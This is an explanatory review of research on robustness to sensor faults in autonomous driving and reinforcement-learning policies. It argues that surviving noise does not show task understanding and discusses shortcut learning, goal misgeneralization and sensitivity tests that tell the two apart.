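Adding a second sensor helps only if the policy can still work when one of them fails. A network trained with both always working may come to depend on both. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) introduced Sensor Dropout, which addresses this by switching off whole sensors at random during training.

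The team used it in the racing simulator TORCS, on tracks without other cars. The policy had three sources of information: ten numbers about the car's motion and position, a laser scanner and a camera. There are 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations with at least one source working. Training began with an equal chance for each combination, so at first each source had a 4/7 chance of being on.

Switching off a sensor reduces the total signal that reaches the later layers, so the method scales up what remains. If sensor i supplies Kᵢ features, and δᵢ is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, the scaling factor is

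$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i K_i}{\sum_i \delta_i K_i}$$

The camera supplied 87.9% of the features. Without it, the method multiplies the remaining features by 1/0.121, or about 8.

In a closed-loop test with Gaussian noise, the policy trained with Sensor Dropout lost 9.8% of its score, falling to 22,900, while a comparison system lost 51.7%, falling to 7,300. Their scores without noise must therefore have been about 25,400 and 15,100.

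The comparison does not isolate the effect of Sensor Dropout, because the other system differed in how it combined the sensors as well as in its training. It consisted of three separate policies, one per sensor, and a network that chose between them. Liu and colleagues describe the noise only as mild and do not give its standard deviation.

The tests with missing sensors are more informative, because they include a network that combines all three sensors but was trained without dropout. That network did badly when it lost the camera. The policy trained with Sensor Dropout could still drive with both the camera and the laser scanner switched off.

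To prevent sudden jerks when a sensor fails, the team also penalized the policy during training if different combinations of sensors led to different actions. With one of the two learning algorithms, the steering variance between combinations fell from 0.118 without Sensor Dropout to 0.082 with it, and to 0.014 with the added penalty. With the other algorithm, Sensor Dropout alone produced nearly all of the reduction.

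In these tests, the failed sensor was already identified, and the system switched it off. A sensor that keeps delivering wrong readings is a harder problem because the policy must first detect the fault.

### Rejecting surprising readings

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, detect faults with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Their main experiments use DreamerV3. Before the new readings x arrive, the model gives each possible internal state z a probability p based on its memory h. After receiving them, it calculates a new probability q. The surprise is the difference between the two distributions:

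$$D = \sum_z q(z\mid h,x)\,\ln\frac{q(z\mid h,x)}{p(z\mid h)}$$

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to a clear road and 10% to a blocked one. The surprise is 0 if the readings leave these probabilities unchanged, and 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.8, if the readings swap them.

When the surprise is unusually high, the agent looks for a set of sensors that produces less of it and ignores the others. Seven sensors have 127 possible combinations, too many to try at every step, so the team uses a faster search that performed about as well in most tests. The agent trained without noise but with random sensors missing, so that switching one off would not itself raise the surprise.

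The closed-loop tests in CARLA covered turning right, obeying a stop sign and driving on a four-lane road. Zero to five sensors were faulty, with Gaussian noise, glare, unstable brightness or delay. As more sensors failed, the standard agent's score often fell to around zero or below. The agent that rejected sensors with surprising readings usually had the highest score, and its score fell only slightly, although delays worsened every agent's performance.

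An agent trained with Gaussian noise did about as well as the surprise-based agent in the Gaussian test, but noticeably worse when other faults became severe. Rejecting surprising readings therefore has the advantage that developers don't need to know the type of fault in advance.

The sensors made the task easier than it would be for a real car. At least one of them always stayed clean, and four of the seven were top-down maps that the simulator drew from its own data on the road and traffic. A single clean map may contain most of what the agent needs.

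A more basic difficulty is that real events can be surprising too. If a pedestrian steps into the road and only the lidar detects it, the least surprising choice is to ignore the lidar. Zollicoffer and colleagues let developers name sensors that the agent must always use, but the agent then uses them even when they are faulty.

The team also developed a version for cars with a single sensor. It rejects an image if the world model's reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, then drives on the model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives. In CARLA, corrupting more of the images generally did more harm than corrupting them more strongly, probably because the predictions drift further from reality the longer the agent goes without a usable image.

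### Faults in part of an image

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes VG-SAF, a system that estimates the reliability of each region of the camera image and lidar map. The aim is to avoid rejecting a whole camera because of mud on one corner of its lens.

During training, a program damages the input and records the damage M to each pixel, from 0 for none to 1 for complete destruction. The network learns to match its estimate of unreliability V to

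$$\ln V = \ln V_{\text{clean}} + \alpha M$$

For most of the estimates, α is 3, so a destroyed pixel should have an unreliability e³ (about 20) times that of a clean one. The system then multiplies the features from each region by a weight that shrinks exponentially as V rises. A second weight divides the weighting between the camera and the lidar, and each sensor gets at least 15%.

The closed-loop test used 36 CARLA routes with an average length of 1.5 km, none of them used in training. On each route, a faulty sensor had the same type of fault in every frame. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. A car that completes 90% of a route with a factor of 0.5 scores 45. These are the average scores:

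| Policy | Camera faulty | Lidar faulty | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the faulty sensor | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

TransFuser is an established network that learns to combine the two sensors but does not estimate their reliability. VG-SAF beat it in all three comparisons, by 8.5 to 13.7 points. Each average score comes from three runs through the routes, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 points. If these describe the variation between runs, the gains are 1.7 to 2.6 standard errors, and with so few runs none is significant at the 5% level on its own.

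The table has no clean condition, so it shows which policy drove best with faulty sensors but not how much each policy's performance dropped. It also omits a lidar-only policy with a working lidar, which would be a useful reference for the camera test. Such a policy cannot detect traffic lights, but its score would show whether a damaged camera is still worth using.

VG-SAF trained on all eight camera faults and five lidar faults in the test, though on different roads and with different random draws. The result therefore shows that it was prepared for known types of fault. If TransFuser trained only on clean images, some of VG-SAF's gain may come from training on faults rather than from its reliability estimates.

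Tao and colleagues define severity as the average damage over all pixels. For several faults, they also checked the reliability estimates at severities beyond the training range. The last column gives the average severity in the most severe third of the test cases:

| Fault | Severity in training | Severity in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: patches of noise | 10–40% | 45% |
| Camera: dirt on the lens | 5–30% | 59% |
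| Camera: motion blur | 23–68% | 91% |
| Camera: low light | 30–65% | 60% |
| Lidar: blocked sector | 8–25% | 64% |
| Lidar: noisy measurements | 20–60% | 54% |

Each of these faults raised the estimated unreliability to at least 5.7 times its clean level, but a shift in the camera's colours barely changed it. Even a total loss of the camera signal reduced the system's trust in the camera by only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for a total loss of the lidar signal. The driving scores combine all the faults, so they don't show how driving changed as any one fault became more severe.

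The team also tested random missing pixels and elliptical patches, which matched none of the training faults exactly. With about half of both inputs damaged, the typical error in the planned route was 1.3 metres without the reliability weights and 0.3 metres with them. This is an open-loop result, because the comparison applied different weights to the same images. It suggests that the method can handle new patterns of damage, but finding out whether the car also crashes less would require a closed-loop test.

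### Street photographs as a backup

A car can also use information from outside its own sensors. In *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026), the planner receives features from 20 stored street photographs covering roughly the next 100 metres of the car's route. If snow covers the camera, a photograph taken in better weather may show a stop sign ahead. A learned gate controls how much the photographs influence the plan, in case they are outdated or show the wrong place.

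The tests used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark that falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It scores a planned route in a recorded scene, then further plans in artificial views of altered situations. The planner does not have to keep driving after its own mistakes.

With clean cameras, the photographs raised the scores of all four planners that the team tested on the benchmark's hard scenes. The weakest planner rose from 24.7 to 32.4 points and the strongest from 48.9 to 49.6. Yeon and colleagues report that the photographs also make planning more robust when the cameras are corrupted. But because the photographs also raise scores with clean cameras, a planner could score higher under corruption without losing fewer points to it.

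Old photographs show the road but not the current traffic. In the artificial views, the photographs helped all four planners stay on the drivable area, but three scored worse on avoiding collisions. The strongest planner's collision-avoidance score fell from 91.8 to 87.2, while its score for progress along the route rose from 59.0 to 70.5. A closed-loop test with a blocked camera and moving traffic would show whether a car using old photographs keeps driving towards vehicles hidden from its camera.

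## Does a controller that survives noise understand its task?

A controller that survives noise does not necessarily understand its task. It can do without the information the noise destroyed, but so can a controller that ignores its sensors entirely.

Here, a policy "understands" its task to the extent that its behaviour changes correctly when relevant facts change, such as the position of the goal, and stays the same when irrelevant facts change, such as the colour of the walls. A noise test checks only whether behaviour stays the same.

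### The argument and its gaps

The argument from noise tolerance to understanding has three steps:

1. The policy succeeds with noisy readings, so it relies on features that the noise leaves intact.
2. It relies on features that the noise leaves intact, so it relies on what defines the task.
3. It relies on what defines the task, so it understands the task.

The first step fails for a policy that ignores its sensors, such as one that always turns left at a fork because the goal is on the left in every map.

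The move from stable features to task-defining features fails for another reason. A feature resists noise if it is large, bright or repeated, and none of this makes it part of the task. Suppose the brightness of a small sign shows which way to turn, and in training the wall behind it always happens to have the same brightness as the sign. The sign covers 4 pixels and the wall 400. Bright and dark differ by 1, each pixel has an independent Gaussian error of σ, and the policy compares the average of n pixels with the midpoint. It turns the right way with probability

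$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below z. With the goal equally often on either side, the success rates in per cent are:

| Policy | No noise | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | No noise, wall brightness reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sign | 100 | 84 | 69 | 58 | 100 |
| Reads the wall | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
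| Always turns left | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy that uses the wall would score far higher on a noise test than the policy that uses the sign, although the wall policy goes the wrong way every time the two cues conflict. The sign policy uses the right cue but still fails under heavy noise. At σ = 5, no policy could score above 58% from a single reading of the sign, so these failures don't show that the sign policy misunderstands the task.

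Reading the wall is a *shortcut*, a rule that gives the right actions in training but does not depend on what defines the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

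They also recount an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour but were actually smelling the paint. A noise test is roughly equivalent to dimming the lights, which would not have revealed this because the rats were not using their eyes.

### Policies trained to use less information

The best argument that noise tolerance is linked to understanding comes from policies that learn to discard information. If a policy uses only the information its task requires, errors in the rest can't affect it. Its noise tolerance would then be a by-product of having learned which information is relevant.

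Pacelli and Majumdar (2018), in *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks*, turned this idea into a training objective. Their policy chooses its actions from an internal summary x̃ of the state x, and training minimizes

$$\sum_t \left( \mathbb{E}[c_t] + \frac{1}{\beta}\, I(x_t;\tilde{x}_t) \right)$$

Here c is the cost of doing the task badly, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much the summary reveals about the state. If a robot is equally likely to be in any of four cells, a summary that identifies the cell carries two bits, one that says only "left half" or "right half" carries one bit, and one that never changes carries none. β sets how much weight the objective gives to information relative to cost. Pacelli and Majumdar try several values of β and keep the policy that uses the least information while its expected cost stays below a limit.

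They also prove a bound on the cost under noise. Let p be the joint distribution of states, summaries and actions when the robot knows its state exactly, and p̃ the distribution when it has to rely on its sensors. A standard inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[c_t] \le \ln \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{c_t}\right] + D(\tilde p\,\|\,p)$$

where D is the same measure of the difference between two distributions that the surprise-based driving agents used. As long as D is no larger than I/β, I/β can replace it, and adding up the time steps gives an upper limit on the total cost. The training objective is an approximation of this limit. The proof covers errors in sensing while the task stays as it was in training. A new goal or a new map is outside it.

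The first test used a row of five cells with the goal in cell 3 and lava in cell 5. The robot started in cell 1, 2 or 4. Its sensor reported the correct cell half the time and a random wrong one otherwise. Whatever the sensor reported, the trained policy moved the robot left three times, which brought it to cell 1 from any start, and then right twice to the goal. The robot could therefore never enter the lava. Over 500 simulations, this policy did better and varied less than one that acted as if the robot were in the most likely cell.

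This plan is sensible, and it uses a fact about the task, that the wall stops the robot. But it depends on the wall staying where it was. If the wall stood one cell further left, the same five moves from cell 1 or 2, where the robot starts in 70% of runs, would leave it one cell short of the goal, even with a perfect sensor.

Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, extended the method to policies that learn by trial and error. In a continuous version of the lava task, the robot had five time steps to come to rest 3 metres from a wall, with lava starting 5 metres from it. The comparison policy had the same structure but no penalty for information. Both trained with a typical position error of 1 cm. The table gives average costs, so lower is better:

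| Typical position error | Ordinary policy | Bottleneck policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm (as in training) | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| 3 cm | 31.6 | 36.6 |
| 10 cm | 35.7 | 36.0 |
| 32 cm | 66.3 | 36.2 |
| 1 m | 172.4 | 37.4 |

The bottleneck policy had again learned to drive into the wall and then go right. Its curve is flat because it hardly uses the sensor, which also makes its cost 17% higher in the training condition.

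A second experiment required some use of the sensor. A robot on a line had to use a 64 × 64 pixel camera to be under a ball when the ball landed. With clean images, the ordinary policy ended 9 cm from the ball on average and the bottleneck policy 18 cm. With Gaussian noise of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the ordinary policy ended 187 cm away and the bottleneck policy 27 cm.

The ball started from the same place at the same speed in every trial, so it always landed in the same spot. A policy could succeed by driving to that spot without watching the ball. The robot's starting position did vary, and a robot that never moved would have missed by 106 cm on average, so the bottleneck policy must have taken something useful from the images. It is unknown whether the policy used the ball or the wall behind it. Throwing the ball at a different speed would have shown which.

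Pacelli and Majumdar replaced the brick wall in the background with seven other textures. The bottleneck policy came closer to the ball than the ordinary policy did with every texture except a reddish one similar to the bricks. Judging by its costs, however, the bottleneck policy still missed by more than a metre with two textures.

The third experiment is the strongest evidence for the link, because it changed one fact that mattered and one that mostly didn't. A robot arm had to pick up a mug it saw through a depth camera. Turning a mug barely affects how to grasp it, apart from the handle, while moving it matters a great deal. These are the failure rates over 1,000 trials:

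| Condition | Ordinary policy | Bottleneck policy |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Mug turned to any angle | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| Mug placed over a wider area | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The bottleneck policy lost less when the irrelevant fact changed, but it was no better when the mug was in unfamiliar positions. In both camera experiments, the bottleneck policy also started from the finished ordinary policy and trained further, so part of its advantage could come from the extra training.

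A more basic limit of the method is that "relevant" in the objective means relevant to performance in training. At the fork, the sign and the wall each carry one bit, so the objective does not favour the sign. If the goal is always on the left in training, the smallest sufficient summary is empty. An information bottleneck can therefore favour a shortcut when the shortcut needs less information than the real cue.

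### Six tests that separate robustness from understanding

A noise test is an invariance test, since it changes something that should not affect the right action. A sensitivity test instead changes a relevant fact and checks that the controller's behaviour changes to match.

| Test | A policy that uses the right cue | A policy that uses a shortcut or ignores its input |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the input | Falls to the level of a policy without that sensor | Hardly changes if it ignores the input |
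| Reverse the cue | Takes the other branch | Takes the same branch |
| Move the goal | Goes to the new place | Goes to the old place |
| Separate the goal from its usual companion | Goes to the goal | Goes to the companion |
| Change irrelevant appearance | Behaves the same | Fails if the appearance was its shortcut |
| Simplify the task | Does as well or better | Does worse if the shortcut has gone |

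Blanking the input is informative mainly when the policy still works, because it evidently did not need that input. A failure is ambiguous because a blank image removes the shortcut along with the real cue, and may also disrupt a policy that was never trained on one. Reversing the cue avoids this problem because the reversed image looks as ordinary as the original.

Reversed cues work best in pairs. The policy runs on the same map once with each version of the sign, and it passes only if it succeeds both times. A policy that always turns left succeeds in half of the single episodes but passes none of the pairs, while one that guesses passes a quarter of the pairs.

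These tests should run without noise first, on a policy that does well before the change, because a policy that already scores near the minimum can't get much worse. The policy must also be able to observe the change. If the goal moves and no sensor can detect its new location, failure to find it doesn't show whether the policy understands the task.

Geirhos and colleagues also recommend training a baseline without access to the intended cue. If the baseline scores as well as the full policy, the test does not require that cue.

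A controller can be unaffected by changes to its input because it doesn't use that input. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) describes tests on robots that follow written instructions, in which neither rewording the instruction nor replacing it with nonsense hurt performance, because the policy carried out the same memorized movement either way. A robustness test that only reworded the instructions would have given the policy a perfect score.

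Trying to make a policy more robust can cause the same problem, because a policy can easily become insensitive to its input by ignoring it. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests a remedy for sensitivity to wording and checks that the remedy doesn't make the policy ignore the instruction. A developer who trains a navigation policy with sensor noise could make a similar check by repeating the reversed-cue test after training.

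Robustness to one kind of change also doesn't guarantee robustness to another. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model Cosmos Policy ranked second for robustness to visual changes but fifth for success with reworded instructions.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in games where the goal was always in the same place, then moved it. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The game generates new levels, but during training it always put the coin at the right-hand end.

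When the team placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in contrast to a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

A tester could miss this failure even after testing the agent on both familiar and held-out levels, each with and without noise. Every held-out level from the same generator would also have its coin at the end. Noise that hid the coin completely might not affect an agent that always runs to the right.

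Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. They compare two explanations of a route τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it was following some rule d that pursues nothing in particular:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights η are the prior probabilities of each reward and each rule. If the agent earns little and the pursuit of some reward explains its routes better on average than the rules do, it has learned the wrong goal. An efficient run to an empty corner would count as goal misgeneralization, but aimless wandering would not. The SymbolWorld agents that walked straight to the wrong symbol behaved much like the CoinRun agent, but they had received a wrong label, whereas the CoinRun agent's readings were all correct.

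Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and a higher share reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere in it.

Location was a more persistent shortcut in a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The team then enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear during training. Agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location was no longer a perfect guide at much smaller sizes.

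Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line in testing, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the task was to find lines rather than yellow things, and training was consistent with either task. A tester therefore has to decide which facts define the task before running the test.

In a fourth game, agents earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the team tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, they still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, wasting time on extra keys that earned nothing.

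### Failing at easier games

An agent may fail after a change because the new version is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making the task easier. Their software, HackAtari, alters classic Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory, and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars.

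In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's height as a shortcut for estimating the ball's. Earlier work found that agents used this shortcut and performed worse when researchers hid the opponent's paddle or changed how it moved. The HackAtari variation keeps that paddle still while the ball moves towards the agent, which should not hurt a player that watches the ball.

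Sensor noise might not have revealed the shortcut. The paddle is larger than the ball, so it would stay visible at noise levels that hide the ball. An agent that watched the paddle could therefore look more robust than one that watched the ball.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games with several standard algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA. Each agent played 30 episodes per game. For comparison, about 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15.

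People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games in this comparison. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents lost even more. But IMPALA still averaged above the level of expert human players over a larger set of variations. Its losses therefore suggest that it relied on details of the original games, not that it played poorly in general.

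The team also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Colour changes had very little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. The best of them, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Cleaner input removed the agents' dependence on appearance but not shortcuts such as the one in Pong, which links one object to another.

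People always played the variation last, so practice may explain some of their improvement, though it can't explain the agents' losses. Most of the algorithms date from 2015 to 2018, and each agent had learned a single game, so the results may not apply to models with broader training.

### Shortcuts in driving

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for shortcuts in a driving policy that had no sensor errors. The policy receives an exact list of vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles, traffic lights and stop signs in CARLA, along with a simple road map. It learned by imitating an expert program with hand-written driving rules. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, its driving score was 92.4, compared with 97.0 for the expert.

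Because the input is a list, the team could change one fact in a scene and see how the plan changed:

| Change to the scene | Appropriate plan | The policy's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks moved to the opposite lane | Drive straight on | Swerve as if they were still ahead |
| Cones removed, warning sign left in the lane | Drive around the sign | Carry on without reacting |
| Car turned by about 10–15° while waiting for oncoming traffic | Keep waiting | Drive on at normal speed |
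| Car placed less than 6 metres from a vehicle that is about to pull out | Slow down or wait | Drive at 36 km/h |

The policy responds oddly to the car's own angle because of how the expert program drove. The expert started to turn out only when the road was clear, so an angled car in the training data always meant a clear road. The policy learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear, and the team found this effect in all four scenes where they measured it.

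Noise in the positions of oncoming cars would hardly affect a policy that had already stopped using those positions. At that moment, the dangerous policy would pass a noise test more easily than one that still used them.

These results are plans for a few edited scenes and don't measure crash rates over many drives. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute most of the flaws to the limited variety of obstacles in CARLA and the rigid behavior of the expert program, so policies trained on richer data may not have them.

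The team also tried giving the policy its current speed, and it drove worse. They attribute this to *causal confusion*, in which an imitator mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the light can learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road. Speed can mislead similarly, because a car that is stationary in one frame of a recording is usually still stationary in the next.

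A policy can seem almost immune to camera faults if it plans from the car's own motion instead of the images. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested VAD, a planner that receives both camera images and data on the car's motion. When the images were blank, VAD recognized its surroundings much less well, but its planned route barely changed. A small network with no camera input, given only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and driving command, matched the leading planners on the usual open-loop scores for route error and collisions. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) concludes that a low open-loop error reveals little about whether a planner uses the scene. In a closed-loop test, a car that drove by its own motion alone would soon fail to follow a bend in the road.

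### Noise tolerance and unfamiliar conditions

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, found no tendency for MiniGrid agents that tolerated more noise to cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Such a tendency would be expected if noise tolerance reflected understanding. The study is mainly about theories of consciousness, but its agents are ordinary grid-world policies trained to imitate a program. They saw two brief cues, moved around an empty room, and then had to report both cues.

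One type of agent kept the cues in four memory slots. Another type had the same slots plus a module that monitored the agent's own decisions. Phua added Gaussian noise to the slots, not to the sensors, and recorded the level at which accuracy fell to 75%. The signals in the slots had a standard deviation of 1. Over 20 training runs, the simpler agents fell to 75% accuracy at noise of about 0.04, while the agents with the monitoring module were still above 75% at 0.50, the highest level tested.

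Phua also measured how much accuracy the agents lost in conditions that differed from training. Higher values of a combination of three internal measures predicted larger losses, with a correlation of 0.79, or 0.62 when Phua predicted each case from the others. One of the three was how well an agent's confidence matched its accuracy, which was near chance in every agent without the monitoring module. The noise-tolerant type therefore had the characteristics associated with larger losses in unfamiliar conditions, and Phua treats sensitivity to noise and poor performance in unfamiliar conditions as different kinds of failure.

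This is weak evidence at best. The confidence measure mostly separates one type of agent from the rest, so the result could reflect some other difference between them. In a smaller set of five runs, two of the noise-tolerant agents reached the 75% limit at noise of only about 0.17. The noise was also internal, and sensor noise might give a different result.

### Is behaviour enough?

These tests measure understanding only by behaviour, which may seem too low a standard because a lookup table with a stored answer for every test would pass them all without understanding anything in the everyday sense.

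Geirhos and colleagues share the worry and suggest a rule for interpreting results. They adapt it from Lloyd Morgan, a psychologist who warned in 1903 against explaining an animal's behaviour by higher mental processes when lower ones would do. Their version for machine learning is that nobody should credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its performance. The network may still have the ability, but the burden of proof is on whoever claims it does.

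A stored table also fails when the tester keeps generating new combinations of features. With 20 goal positions, 20 agent positions, 10 wall layouts and 5 colour schemes, there are 20,000 possible scenes. A table that stores answers for 200 of them can handle 1% of new random draws. Passing tests on new combinations is strong evidence that the policy's rule covers these four kinds of change, but not that it covers any others.

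Inspecting a network's internals does not settle whether it understands its task either. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), robots given instructions that named a new target often still went for the original one, even though a linear readout of the policies' internal signals could identify the new target. Maps of influential pixels can also mislead. In Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which gave the impression that the agent was following the ball. The lane-keeping networks could leave the road while their attention maps stayed stable.

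Evidence from inside a network is more convincing when researchers alter an internal signal and the behaviour changes as predicted. This is still a sensitivity test, applied to the network's internal signals instead of its input.

A behavioural standard can also be fairer to simple policies than one that demands human-like reasoning. Pacelli and Majumdar describe how people catch a ball by adjusting their running speed to keep it at the same place in their field of vision, without calculating where it will land. This rule uses very little information, yet it works for new throws and when wind changes the ball's path. Going to the place where the ball has always landed is even simpler, but it would fail at the first different throw.
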